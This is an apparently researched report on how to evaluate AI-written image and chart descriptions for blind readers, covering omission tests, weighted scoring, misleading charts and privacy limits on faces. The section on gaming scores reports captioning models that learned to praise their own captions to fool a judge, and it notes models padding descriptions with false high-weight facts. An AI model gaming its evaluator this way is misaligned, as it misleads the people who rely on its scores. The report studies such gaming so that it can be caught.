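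### A test that can detect omissions

One solution is to give participants a task with a known answer. Researchers could collect 200 photos of rooms, half with a fault that someone has confirmed on site, and have several models describe each photo. A participant hears one description and says whether they would rent the flat and what, if anything, they would want repaired first. The question shouldn't mention the specific fault. Without the fault-free photos, someone who suspected every flat would get a perfect score.

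The researchers should count confident wrong answers separately from "I can't tell" answers. A tenant who knows the description is incomplete can ask about the room, but one who wrongly feels sure the room is sound may sign the lease.

*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) used a related test with 92 photos, each paired with a question a blind person had asked about it. The researchers hid the questions from the models and checked whether the models' descriptions answered them anyway. This is a good test of anticipating a reader's needs, but the researchers judged the descriptions themselves, and people can ask only about what they suspect is in a photo.

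The other solution is to disclose the missing facts after the first rating and ask for a second. Huh and colleagues came close to this by giving some BLV evaluators a description in place of the image, although such a description can have gaps of its own. For the rental photograph, the ratings might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Description | Ceiling | First rating | Fact disclosed | Second rating |
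|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dry | 4 | A light switch by the door | 4 |
| A | Damp | 4 | The damp patch and the bucket | 1 |
| B | Damp | 3 | The sofa, window, plant and floor | 3 |

The drop from 4 to 1 measures how much the omission mattered to this reader. The light switch is a control, since people may lower a rating just because they learn that something was missing. Someone who can see the photo should list the missing facts before any ratings come in, so that the ratings can't influence the list.

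A developer can then check whether an automatic score predicts the second rating or the right decision. For the damp room, a metric that agreed perfectly with the first ratings would rank Description A above B, even though B is more useful to a tenant.

With 200 descriptions, a correlation as small as about 0.14 would be distinguishable from chance, compared with 0.24 for the 68 descriptions in the Wikipedia study. Forty blind participants rating 20 descriptions each would provide four ratings per description. In the Wikipedia study, most BLV participants took 1.5 to 2.5 hours to rate 19 descriptions, and received $75. At that rate, payments would total about $3,000, plus extra for the time the second ratings take.

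## Scoring emphasis, order and softened wording

A tenant learns more from a description that mentions the damp patch first than from one that lists "slight discolouration" last, but the two can get nearly the same scores for precision and coverage. A scorer can capture the difference by weighting each fact and recording how the description words it and where it appears. Setting the weights is the hardest part, and research on text summaries offers a tested method.

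### Weights from what people choose to say

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the pyramid method for scoring summaries of news articles. Several people summarize the same articles. Annotators then look for content units that the summaries share, each no longer than a clause, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that express it. In one set of four, every summary said that two Libyans had been accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit had a weight of 4. Three summaries dated the indictment to 1991, so the date had a weight of 3. The method is named for the pyramid that the units usually form when ranked by weight, with a few that everyone mentions at the top and many that only one person mentions at the bottom.

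pyramid score = total weight of the units stated ÷ highest total possible with that many units

Suppose six possible tenants know everything in the rental photograph, and each chooses what to keep in a very short description. All six keep the damp patch, four keep the bucket, two the window, two the floor, one the sofa and one the plant. These invented counts serve as weights. Description A states four facts with a combined weight of 6. The four highest-weighted facts total 14, so A's pyramid score is 6/14, or 43%. Description B states only the damp patch and the bucket, which are the two highest-weighted facts, so it scores 100%.

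The pyramid score suits alt text with a strict length limit, because it measures how well the writer used the space. It doesn't penalize B for leaving out the window, but weighted coverage does, because it divides by the weight of all the listed facts. Under weighted coverage, A scores 6 out of 16 and B scores 10 out of 16.

Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, tested how many people it takes to get stable weights. They collected ten summaries for each of three sets of articles and treated scores based on nine summaries as reliable. When the weights came from a single summary, comparisons between two other summaries disagreed with the reliable result 35% of the time. With five summaries, they disagreed 10% of the time, and most of those errors missed a real difference. The study treated score differences below 0.06 as meaningless. Five readers is a sensible minimum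 for image descriptions too, although these results come from 100-word news summaries.

Nenkova and Passonneau based the weights on what people write because reliable ratings of summaries are hard to get. For image descriptions, weights based on sighted people's writing would reflect what sighted people notice. Blind readers can't choose facts that nobody has told them about. Reading the full list of facts to blind readers and asking which they would keep avoids both problems.

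### What people keep when space is short

Muehlbradt and Kane (2022), in *What's in an ALT Tag?*, came close to that design. They asked six blind people, each with a sighted friend or partner, to write captions together for up to 15 photos. Each group of photos had a purpose: a clothing catalogue, ideas for a new house, or an album of a friend's trip. The pairs wrote 72 captions and then set out to cut each by about half, but they attempted only 56.

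In the clothing captions, participants often cut hats, sunglasses and purses. In the travel captions, they kept what people were doing and roughly where, but cut details of the landscape. They also dropped facts that readers could infer, such as the trunk in the middle of a tree house. The short clothing and travel captions had more similar wording than the long ones, which suggests that the pairs partly agreed on what was essential.

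The pairs didn't always agree on what to cut. For a photo of a woman in a summer outfit, some kept her headband and the matching towel, while others cut both and lost every mention of the American flag. One blind participant said the easiest things to cut were "the things that make it human", but that those things really mattered. What people cut therefore doesn't reliably show what they value.

The study is also small, and only the sighted partners edited the text during the shortening task. Blind participants asked 198 questions while writing the original captions, including whether there was anything else important in the picture, but they still depended on what their partners told them.

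Shortening also changed how certain the captions sounded. One pair wrote that a white building "looks like it belongs in the Middle East", then shortened this to "Middle-Eastern style". Another replaced a description of a window with "keyhole window", a term for a different shape. Someone checking short descriptions should therefore look for overstatement as well as softening.

### A scoring procedure

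The following steps put these findings to use.

1. Someone who can see the image lists its facts before reading any of the descriptions.
2. At least five intended readers hear the purpose and the whole list. Each says which facts they would keep in a very short description, and the number who keep a fact becomes its weight.
3. Two people independently mark each fact as stated, softened, omitted or wrong, without knowing who or what wrote the description.
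4. They record the word at which each fact begins.
5. They check every statement in the description against the image, including statements about things that aren't on the list.
6. They report precision, weighted coverage, order and length as separate results.

The fact list and the weights based on people's choices come from the pyramid method, and separate scores for precision and coverage are standard practice. The procedure adds having blind readers choose from a full list, giving partial credit for softened facts, and scoring order by pairs of facts. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on image descriptions.

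For the rental photograph, the weights are 6 for the damp patch, 4 for the bucket, 2 each for the window and floor, and 1 each for the sofa and plant. Softened facts get half credit. Description E adds the window to Description B: "A damp patch on the ceiling with a bucket under it, and a large window."

| Description | Facts stated | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sofa, window, plant, floor | 4 of 6 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
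| B | Damp patch, bucket | 2 of 6 | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| C | All six, with the damp patch softened | 5.5 of 6 | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| E | Damp patch, bucket, window | 3 of 6 | 12 of 16 (75%) |

As with the earlier weights, B moves ahead of A, and so does E, although both have lower plain coverage.

Description C is more troublesome because it has the highest weighted coverage even though it calls the damp patch "slight discolouration" and mentions it last. This result depends on how much credit a softened fact earns, which here is half. C scores 63% with no credit and 100% with full credit, and it beats E whenever the credit is more than one-third. No study has established the right amount, so it is best to report the whole range of scores.

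Finer grades of credit probably wouldn't help. Before the pyramid method, judges at an annual summarization evaluation estimated how much of each unit's meaning a summary expressed, in steps of 20%. Nenkova and Passonneau cite research in which people repeated their own judgements only 82% of the time. A written rule for one intermediate grade should be easier to apply consistently. For example, a fact could count as softened if the wording could also describe a milder condition that wouldn't affect the reader's decision. "Slight discolouration" meets that test because it could also describe old paint.

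The score also depends on how someone divides the image into facts. Later researchers tried to define the smallest unit of content more precisely, but *QAPyramid* (2024) notes that the definition remained ambiguous. Nenkova and Passonneau also observed that when two units are related, the one with the lower weight usually depends on the other, although their score treats the two as independent. For example, description C gets all 4 points for the bucket, even though a bucket among the furniture suggests cleaning rather than a leak. If the listed fact were "a bucket under the damp patch", C would earn only half credit, and its weighted coverage would fall to 11 of 16, below E's.

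### Scoring the order

Weighted coverage would be the same if C mentioned the ceiling first, so order needs its own score. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Where It Counts*, proposed one called the Salience Coherent Match Index (SCMI). It compares the order of objects in a description with a reference list ranked by importance:

SCMI = length of the longest sequence in the same order as the reference ÷ number of objects in the reference

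The objects in the sequence don't have to be next to each other in the description. Suppose the reference order for the rental photograph is damp patch, bucket, window, floor, sofa, plant. Description C mentions the sofa, window, plant, floor, bucket and damp patch. The longest sequence that matches the reference order has two objects, such as the window followed by the floor, so C scores 2 out of 6.

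Descriptions A and B also score 2 out of 6. SCMI combines presence with order and counts every object equally, so it can't distinguish a description that omits the leak from one that mentions only the leak. A separate order score avoids this by considering only the facts that a description states:

order score = pairs with the heavier fact first ÷ all pairs of stated facts with different weights

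The table also includes Description F, the version written from the specification for tenants, which begins "A living room with a damp patch on the ceiling".

| Description | SCMI | Order score | Words before the ceiling damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | Never mentioned |
| B | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 of 6 | 1 of 13 | 13 |
| E | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| F | 6 of 6 | 13 of 13 | 5 |

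C's low order score is now a reason not to rely on its high weighted coverage. The order score is not useful alone, since B gets full marks for putting just two facts in the right order. The last column is probably the easiest for a developer to interpret, because it gives the number of words a listener must hear before learning about the fault. None of these figures measures how much space each fact gets, so a scorer should also note when a minor fact takes up most of the description.

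Liang and colleagues used SCMI to test Salience-LLaVA, a model they trained to mention important objects first. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photos, the original LLaVA model scored 0.36. Training on captions in the desired order raised this to 0.51, and adding a component that estimates each object's importance raised it to 0.60. Qwen3.6, a more recent model, scored 0.50 when the researchers gave it two examples and told it to mention objects from most to least important. Prompting alone may therefore be a reasonable first attempt, though Gemma 4 scored only 0.25 with the same prompt.

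The reference rankings came from software trained on where people look in pictures, which is a questionable basis for describing images to people who can't see them. Liang and colleagues checked the rankings with four men with low vision, who picked the three most important objects in each of 30 images. Agreement was good (kappa 0.70, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). But only one participant judged each image, and he had a list of candidate objects and a description by GPT-5 to help him. Participants also had no specific purpose, such as renting a flat.

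### When accurate words are too general

A description can use neutral wording and still be too vague to help. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, tested models on 324 photos with culturally specific content, all taken by blind people. They inspected 100 captions from the two best models, Qwen2-VL and Idefics3, and found that 31% and 33%, respectively, were accurate but generic. These captions left out details such as the names of symbols and cultural figures, or the presence of a non-English script.

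One photo showed a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane. A model called it "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight" and said its inscriptions hinted at its cultural significance. The caption omits the country and the value, which someone sorting money needs.

The automatic metric didn't reveal the problem. Qwen2-VL scored 75.9 on an ordinary set of photos and 76.9 on the cultural set, while Idefics3 scored 76.0 and 75.5. Both models are old, and newer ones may recognize more. The scoring problem remains, because the vague caption would get full marks against a list containing only "a coin". Listing "a coin", "500 won" and "South Korean" separately would show what the caption leaves out.

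Scorers can also check whether a description covers the kinds of content that blind readers ask for. Nagarajan did this with word lists for the 150 artwork descriptions in *CANVAS*. The models were prompted to describe colours, textures, mood and atmosphere, and they nearly always did. Every description mentioned colour, and for each model at least 98% mentioned mood. The models weren't prompted to describe layout, which helps explain why explicit layout words were rare. For each model, at most 10% of descriptions signalled uncertainty with a word such as "seems" or "appears".

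Word lists are quick enough to run on every description, but they are crude. The most common "texture" word was "soft", which often referred to light. For rental photos, a list of words for damage would correctly flag Description A for review, but it would pass "no sign of damp" in a room with a leak, because the phrase mentions damp. A second list, with words such as "slight" and "minor", could help reviewers find softened facts.

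Nagarajan proposes sending descriptions that contain no layout words to a human reviewer. In this set, that rule would have flagged 125 of the 150 descriptions. When a check flags that many, it is better to change the prompt first.

### Disagreement about the weights and labels

Averaging weights can hide disagreement. If half the readers think the flag on the headband is essential and half would cut it, the average weight matches neither group's view. When people disagree because their purposes differ, the scorer should keep separate sets of weights and report a score for each. When they share a purpose, the scorer can recalculate the results with each person's weights and report how often the ranking changes.

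Counting votes also undervalues facts that are vital to only a few readers, such as a step at the door for someone who uses a wheelchair. The specification should mark such facts "must state", whatever their weight.

Dropping the weights would avoid these arguments, but the plant would again count as much as the damp patch. A 2019 revision of the pyramid method dropped its weights, according to *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024).

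Models can also choose the weights. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) used pass-or-fail criteria for each image to train small captioning models. Five vision-language models describe the image. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares these descriptions with the caption from the model in training and turns the gaps into criteria weighted 1 (minor), 2 (important) or 3 (critical). The training reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, the same formula as weighted coverage.

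With a 100-word limit, the 7-billion-parameter version scored about 12 points higher on CaptionQA than the model it started from, so weighted criteria can help a model use limited space well. But a detail counts as accurate only if at least three of the five models mention it, so the damp patch would not become a criterion if only two mentioned it.

People also disagree about whether a text states a fact. Nenkova and colleagues had six pairs of annotators mark the same summaries. Their agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The resulting pyramid scores agreed better, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, but two people can reach the same total by crediting different facts. For the rental photograph, crediting the bucket gives the same 4 points as crediting the window and the floor, so it is worth checking agreement on the heaviest facts separately,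 and comparing any model judge with human labels for those facts before relying on it.

### Ways to game the scores

A model trained or selected on a score may learn to raise it without describing images better. For comparison with RubiCap, Huang and colleagues trained models on a judge's overall score from 0 to 10. The smaller models learned to write captions that praised themselves instead of describing the picture, with lines such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The judge gave these captions high scores. But when a different judge compared captions in pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the same model before this training only 7.8% of the time.

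*VCap* (2026) instructs its judge to penalize remarks like these and to pay more attention to the main subjects than to "background minutiae". Favoring the main subjects is reasonable for general captions, but it could make a judge overlook a damp ceiling.

Scoring specific facts limits self-praise, but a model can still raise its score by listing everything it can see. Reporting the description's length and order score makes this easier to notice.

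Heavy weights can also reward false statements. If the damp patch is worth 6 points out of 16, a model can raise its score by mentioning damp in every room. Adding a damp patch to Description A raises its weighted coverage by 38 percentage points when the ceiling is damp, but lowers its precision by only 20 points, from 4 of 4 to 4 of 5, when the ceiling is dry. Applying the same weights to precision makes the penalty more realistic. The true statements weigh 6 in total and the false one weighs 6, so precision falls to 50%. This penalty works only if the test set also includes rooms with dry ceilings.

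## Describing charts and data graphics

Most charts come from a table of numbers, so a chart description is easier to check than a description of a room. But the chart's designer has decided what will look large or steep, and a description can pass on a false impression even if everything it states is true.

### Four levels of content

In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) asked 120 people to describe charts and sorted their 2,147 sentences into four levels. The examples in the table paraphrase descriptions of a line chart of technology companies' share prices. The last two columns show how useful blind and sighted readers found each level.

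| Level | What it covers | Example | Blind readers | Sighted readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | Years run along the horizontal axis from 2000 to 2010. | Low | Low |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | Google has the highest price and Microsoft the lowest. | High | Low |
| 3 | Trends and patterns | Prices fluctuate but rise overall, with a sharp drop in 2008–2009. | High | High |
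| 4 | Outside context | The financial crisis caused the drop. | Low | High |

A program can generate the first two levels from the chart's data and specification, without analysing the image. Level 3 requires judging which pattern matters, and level 4 requires knowledge of the world. In 2021, Lundgard and Satyanarayan thought only people could write level 4 descriptions, but vision-language models now produce them readily.

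The rankings come from 30 blind and 90 sighted people. For each chart, they ranked four descriptions, each limited to one level, from least to most useful. Each blind participant ranked descriptions of 15 charts and each sighted participant ranked descriptions of five, which gave 450 sets of rankings per group.

Blind readers ranked Level 1 last most often, but they also ranked it first 101 times out of 450. One reason may be that axis details are useful mainly alongside the numbers. Twelve of the 30 blind readers said that the best descriptions would combine levels, which the ranking task didn't allow. The blind readers rated their own understanding of data visualization at 6.3 out of 7 on average, so people less familiar with charts may want something different.

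### True at every level

Suppose the maker of phone B advertises it with a bar chart of battery life. Phone A lasts 50 hours and phone B lasts 52, and the vertical axis runs from 49 to 53. Each bar's height shows only the part of the value above 49:

apparent ratio = (52 − 49) ÷ (50 − 49) = 3

actual ratio = 52 ÷ 50 = 1.04

In a bar chart comparing two phones, B's bar is three times as tall as A's, although B lasts only 4% longer. The description "B is far taller than A" is accurate about the bars but could mislead someone deciding which phone to buy.

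In a second invented example, a line chart shows that a chain had 40 shops in 2020, 72 in 2024 and 60 in 2026. The sentence "The number of shops rose from 40 to 60" accurately describes a 50% increase, but it omits the loss of 12 shops, or 17%, since 2024. Someone considering a job with the chain would want to know about that loss.

A description can mislead in this way at any of the four levels.

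| Level | True statement | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bar chart compares the battery life of phones A and B. | The axis starts at 49. |
| 2 | The number of shops rose from 40 to 60. | It reached 72 and then fell. |
| 3 | B's bar is far taller than A's. | The difference is 4%. |
| 4 | The chain has grown since a new chief executive arrived in 2021. | The chart gives no cause, and the chain is now shrinking. |

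Precision would miss all four problems, and weighted coverage would catch them only if the scorer had listed the missing facts.

A describer can also overcorrect. "The number of shops has fallen 17% from its peak" is as true as "rose from 40 to 60", but it leaves out that the chain is still 50% larger than it was in 2020. Similarly, "B lasts only 4% longer" makes the gap sound trivial. That's reasonable for batteries, but if 50 and 52 were two candidates' vote counts, the same gap would decide the election. Giving both values lets readers judge whether the gap matters.

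Models can describe the same trend more or less favourably depending on whose data it is. *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini was more likely to use phrases such as "positive outlook" for high-income countries than for other countries with the same data. It described a volatile series labelled South Sudan using phrases such as "persistent economic instability", but described the same series more favourably when it was labelled Switzerland. These examples came from 12 charts chosen because the responses differed so much, so they don't show how common the problem is. Instructing the model to avoid bias made the negative phrases more positive, which could soften bad news that a reader needs. A developer can check for this bias by changing only the country's name and comparing the two descriptions.

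### How captions steer readers

In *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions*, Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021) tested how far a caption's emphasis changes what people remember. They first had 219 people mark the most conspicuous features of 43 line charts, such as a peak or a steep rise. Then they wrote captions about both more and less conspicuous features. Another 2,168 people each saw one chart, usually with a caption, and listed their main takeaways after it disappeared from the screen.

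Captions generally made people more likely to mention the feature described. But when the caption described something inconspicuous, people mentioned the chart's most conspicuous feature more often than the one described. One of the paper's charts shows US mortgage rates, which peaked at 18.45% in 1981. A reader whose caption mentions only a slight rise between 1997 and 1999 will probably still remember the peak.

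The participants could see the charts, so they could check them when the caption stressed a minor point. A blind reader told only that the chain grew from 40 to 60 shops can't check what else the chart shows. The study didn't test blind readers, but the choice of emphasis probably affects them more.

People were more likely to mention a feature when the caption also gave outside context for it, for example by attributing the 1981 peak to runaway inflation. A level 4 explanation therefore adds emphasis as well as information, so a describer should be careful about attaching one to a minor feature.

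Captions that named only a chart's subject and time period had no detectable effect on what people took away from it. A blind reader given such a caption as alt text would learn almost nothing from it.

### What models emphasize

*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 896 charts from scientific papers. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, with about 95% of its statements correct, but it scored only 0.34 for coverage. The coverage score is an F1 score against a single reference description, not the share of important facts conveyed, so true statements that the reference lacks also lower it.

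The models' descriptions tended to focus on how the chart was built. When they included findings, they often described the most visually striking features, such as the darkest cells of a heatmap, whether or not these were the main result. For the shop chart, such a description might emphasise the peak of 72 over the latest figure of 60.

ChartFI's informativeness score may be a poor guide for developers serving blind readers. Its starting weights are 1 for level 1, which includes the axis range, and 6 or 7 for the other levels, because Wang and colleagues wanted descriptions to complement a chart instead of repeating what readers can see. Stating the axis range may prevent a mistake by a reader who can't see the chart, but it would tend to lower the score.

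Wang and colleagues obtained 43 usable descriptions from the charts' own authors, who tended to stress the advantages of their methods and say less about the rest of the data. A describer who copies the paper's account of a chart may repeat that emphasis.

### Repeating, correcting or flagging a distortion

A model can describe the battery chart in three ways. It can repeat the distortion ("B lasts far longer"), correct it silently ("B lasts 52 hours and A lasts 50"), or flag it by adding that the axis starts at 49 and exaggerates the gap. Silent correction gives a blind reader the right numbers but doesn't explain why sighted colleagues think B is far better.

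Misleading charts easily fooled models in early tests. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, asked 19 models from 2023 and 2024 about the data behind 143 misleading charts. The models averaged 26.4% correct, close to the 25.6% expected from guessing and 23.8 percentage points below their average on sound charts. People also did much worse on misleading charts, with 39% accuracy on one set of test charts compared with 80% for sound ones.

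In *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a stricter design. They drew 800 sets of data twice, once fairly and once with a single distortion, and asked the same question about both charts. Each question had seven ordered answers, such as from a strong decrease to a strong increase. The score is the average of:

error on the misleading chart − error on the fair chart

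Suppose the right answer for the two phones is option 2. A model that chooses option 2 on the fair chart and option 5 on the misleading one adds 3 to the total. Subtracting the error on the fair chart avoids counting errors the model would have made without the distortion.

| Model | All eight distortions | Inverted axis | Truncated axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
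| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.15 |

A truncated axis omits part of the scale, as in the phone chart. An inverted axis runs the wrong way, so a rising quantity appears to fall. Inverted axes badly misled most of the models, while truncated axes had little effect on the two Gemini models. The smallest Qwen model scored exactly 0 on truncated axes, but that isn't necessarily a good result, because a model that ignored the bars and always gave the same answer would also score 0.

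A model can identify a distortion in a chart and still answer incorrectly. Mahbub and colleagues also had models write out a chart's data and construction before answering. This lowered the overall score, where lower is better, for eight of the ten models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.099 to 0.024. But Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse. In one case, it wrote that the axis was inverted but still answered from the line's appearance. A description could likewise mention the inverted axis and then give the trend backwards.

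Tonglet and colleagues got their largest gains by extracting the data and hiding the chart from the model that answered. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15 to 20 points for three small models, but extraction errors lowered it by up to 8.5 points on sound charts. The method also has a drawback for descriptions, because a model that receives only the numbers can't report that the axis starts at 49.

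Asking models to flag misleading charts produces many false alarms. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 charts from posts about COVID-19. Earlier researchers had labelled half of the charts misleading. In one version of the test, GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the misleading charts, but only 56% of the charts it flagged were misleading, which implies that it also flagged about two-thirds of the sound ones. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of all charts.

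The prompt probably encouraged suspicion, since it told the models that a chart might be misleading and asked them to decide. Some of the labels are also debatable, because they cover faults of reasoning, such as choosing a convenient period, as well as faults of design. But false alarms also occurred in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), where Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had to name the misleading elements in a chart. All three named some that weren't there, even on charts with no misleading elements. Developers who want to test detection on more varied designs can use the 2,604 real charts that Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) labelled for *Is this chart lying to me?*

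The tests suggest that the better models often recover the right value from a truncated axis, but that models are poor at judging whether a chart needs a warning. None of the tests measured how often a model repeats, corrects or flags a distortion when asked only for a description, and they predate the newest models. A developer can measure this by plotting the same data on a truncated axis and a full one, requesting a description of each chart with the app's usual prompt, and sorting the results into those three groups.

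A model can avoid most of the difficulty by always stating the axis range. It can report that "the axis runs from 49 to 53" without assessing whether the designer meant to deceive anyone.

### Interpretation or raw data

Blind readers disagree about how much a description should interpret a chart. In Lundgard and Satyanarayan's study, 19 of the 30 blind readers were emphatic that it should leave out the author's opinions and outside context. One wanted to "interpret the numbers for myself before I read the analysis". Sighted readers were more receptive to interpretation, and 41% said the most useful descriptions told a story or drew a conclusion.

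The objections to opinions did not extend to trends, which blind readers ranked highly. One reader said that a description should convey how "a layperson sees it, not a statistician". Another found a summary of overall trends more useful than a few extreme values or averages.

Others would rather have the numbers. A participant in *Using Tactile Charts to Support Comprehension and Learning of Complex Visualizations* (2025) thought a blind person would probably find a plain table more practical than a chart. Screen reader users interviewed for *SeeChart* (2023) wanted alt text to give the chart type, axes, trends and outliers, but alt text often gave them no access to most of the data. For example, it might state only the highest and lowest values.

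The case for raw data is strongest when the describer has an interest in the result, as the phone maker does, because a table lets the reader check the claim. But seven years of monthly figures is 84 numbers, which would take nearly three minutes to hear at two seconds each, and the listener has to remember them to notice a reversal. A sighted reader sees the reversal at a glance, so leaving out the trend to stay neutral withholds something the chart plainly shows.

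Another participant in the tactile chart study wanted a table when there was time and a summary when there wasn't. Providing both seems the best general approach, with a description that states the trend and the values that support it, followed by a table for anyone who wants to check. *Striking a Balance* (2022) cites similar advice from Jung and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed blind and low-vision people and recommended basing alt text on the underlying data instead of the shapes on the page. For example, alt text following this advice would say "52 hours against 50" instead of "a much taller bar".

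Causal explanations need more caution, especially when a model supplies them. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout describe 102 charts and label the basis of each claim. In the section on real-world significance, the models labelled 73.9% of their claims speculative, meaning that the claims relied on information the models had not been given. Some of those claims may be true, but a reader who hears them without the label can't distinguish them from what the chart shows.

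Supplying the data table or other text about the chart made the numbers more accurate by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 points for Llama, with no clear change for Gemini. Across all the tests, 77.5% of the numbers that models presented as coming directly from their input matched the reference data. The check was lenient because it accepted any number within 2% or 0.5 of a reference value, whichever was larger. A description that gave both phones 51 hours of battery life would have passed, even though it removed the only difference in the chart.

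### Writing the description

The following procedure draws on these findings, though no study has tested it as a whole.

1. **State the axis range and units.** Say so if a bar chart's axis doesn't start at zero, if an axis runs backwards, or if two lines use different scales.
2. **Give the key values.** For a comparison, give both values and the difference. For a series, give the first, last, highest and lowest values with their dates.
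3. **Name reversals and outliers.** Check the most recent change separately, because a comparison of the first and last values can hide it.
4. **State the uncertainty.** Report any margins of error and say which values are forecasts. If the phones' figures could each be off by three hours, the chart doesn't establish that B lasts longer. Write "about 52" when the number is an estimate from the picture.
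5. **Link the data table.** If there isn't one, a model can extract the values, but the page should label them as estimates until someone has checked them. Keep any explanation of causes separate and say whose it is.

This order is for checking the chart, but the finished text should usually give the main finding before the axis range. The phone chart's description might read: "Bar chart of battery life. Phone B lasts 52 hours and phone A lasts 50, a 4% difference. The axis runs from 49 to 53, so B's bar looks three times as tall."

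If the shop chart's axis starts at zero, its description might read: "Line chart of the chain's shops. The number rose from 40 in 2020 to 72 in 2024, then fell to 60 in 2026. The axis runs from 0 to 80. A table of yearly figures follows."

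## Describing sensitive images when content rules apply

A model can freely include a chart's axis range in its description, but a privacy or content rule may keep it from including the fact a reader needs about a face, a naked body, a corpse or a bank statement.

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper publishes a photo of a street after an air strike. It shows damaged buildings, three people standing, and a dead man on the pavement. A model that avoids graphic content might write, "Three people stand in a street beside damaged buildings." That is accurate, but it seems complete, so a blind reader will probably conclude that nobody in the picture was hurt. If the description ended with "The photo also shows a dead person, whom I have not described", the reader would know something was left out and could ask about it.

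### Where content disappears

A service can lose content at four points between the camera and the listener.

| Point | What happens | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Software blurs or blacks out part of the image before the model receives it. | Only if the app or the model mentions it |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer. | Yes, but often not what it withheld or why |
| Euphemism | The model answers in vaguer or milder words. | Usually not |
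| Output filter | Other software checks the finished text and blocks or changes it. | Yes if the whole reply disappears, but probably not if one sentence does |

A system can notify users when it masks part of an image. In 2023, some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot who uploaded photos got the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat", according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

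Refusals are harder to miss, but they can be uninformative. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report for its first widely available model that accepted images, gives an example in which a user asks for a pictured person's personality type and the desired reply is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI also scored the style of refusals and counted only concise ones as correct. Unlike a sighted user, who can look at the photo and guess what caused such a refusal, a blind user can't tell whether the problem was the face, the clothes or something in the background.

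Euphemism is the most likely source of silent gaps. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States about privacy and AI tools. One complained about cautious descriptions that gave only "two people" and left out who was who, skin tone and gender. OpenAI (2025) requires "refusal or safe completion" for some categories of instruction. A safe completion is a limited answer that stays within the rules, so it would leave a silent gap in a description unless it mentioned the limit.

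Filters can check both a model's inputs and its outputs. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check ChatGPT users' prompts and uploads as well as the model's replies.

Announcing gaps also makes the other descriptions more trustworthy. The formula for the unmentioned damp patch applies here with one new term, *d*, the share of omissions that the service announces. Here *p* is the share of war photos that show a death, *m* is how often the service leaves it out, and there are no false notices:

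P(death | no mention and no notice) = *pm*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*pm*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose one photo in ten shows a death, and the service's descriptions leave out the death in eight of every ten such photos. If the service gives no notice of omissions, a photo whose description mentions no death still has about an 8% chance of showing one. If the service gives notice of nine in ten omissions, the chance falls to about 0.9% for a photo whose description contains neither a mention of death nor a notice.

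### Faces and names

Describing a face means reporting features such as hair or expression, while identifying someone means naming the person from their face. In 2023, the restrictions on Be My AI affected both.

Be My Eyes and OpenAI began testing the app in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. One early user, Jonathan Mosen, used it to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Then, as Deccan Herald reported, the app stopped giving him information about faces, for stated privacy reasons. An OpenAI researcher said the model could recognize mainly public figures and might produce a made-up name for someone "on the threshold of being famous". OpenAI also worried about how the model would describe people's gender or emotions, and about laws in Illinois and Europe that require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint,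 a digital record of a face.

On 18 September, a user of AppleVis (2023), a website for blind users of Apple products, wrote that face descriptions had returned and disappeared again in just over two weeks. The same day, Be My Eyes wrote in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions, and that the app might refuse some photos altogether. Be My Eyes accepted that identification raised legal questions that would take time to resolve, but it wanted basic descriptions of faces restored.

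OpenAI published the system card a week later. The model was supposed to refuse requests to identify a person, state sensitive traits such as age and race, or draw conclusions the image didn't support. In internal tests it refused more than 98% of identification requests. OpenAI said it was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

Current rules still restrict naming people in images. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to its Claude models, states that Claude refuses to name them. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* says the same of its Nova models.

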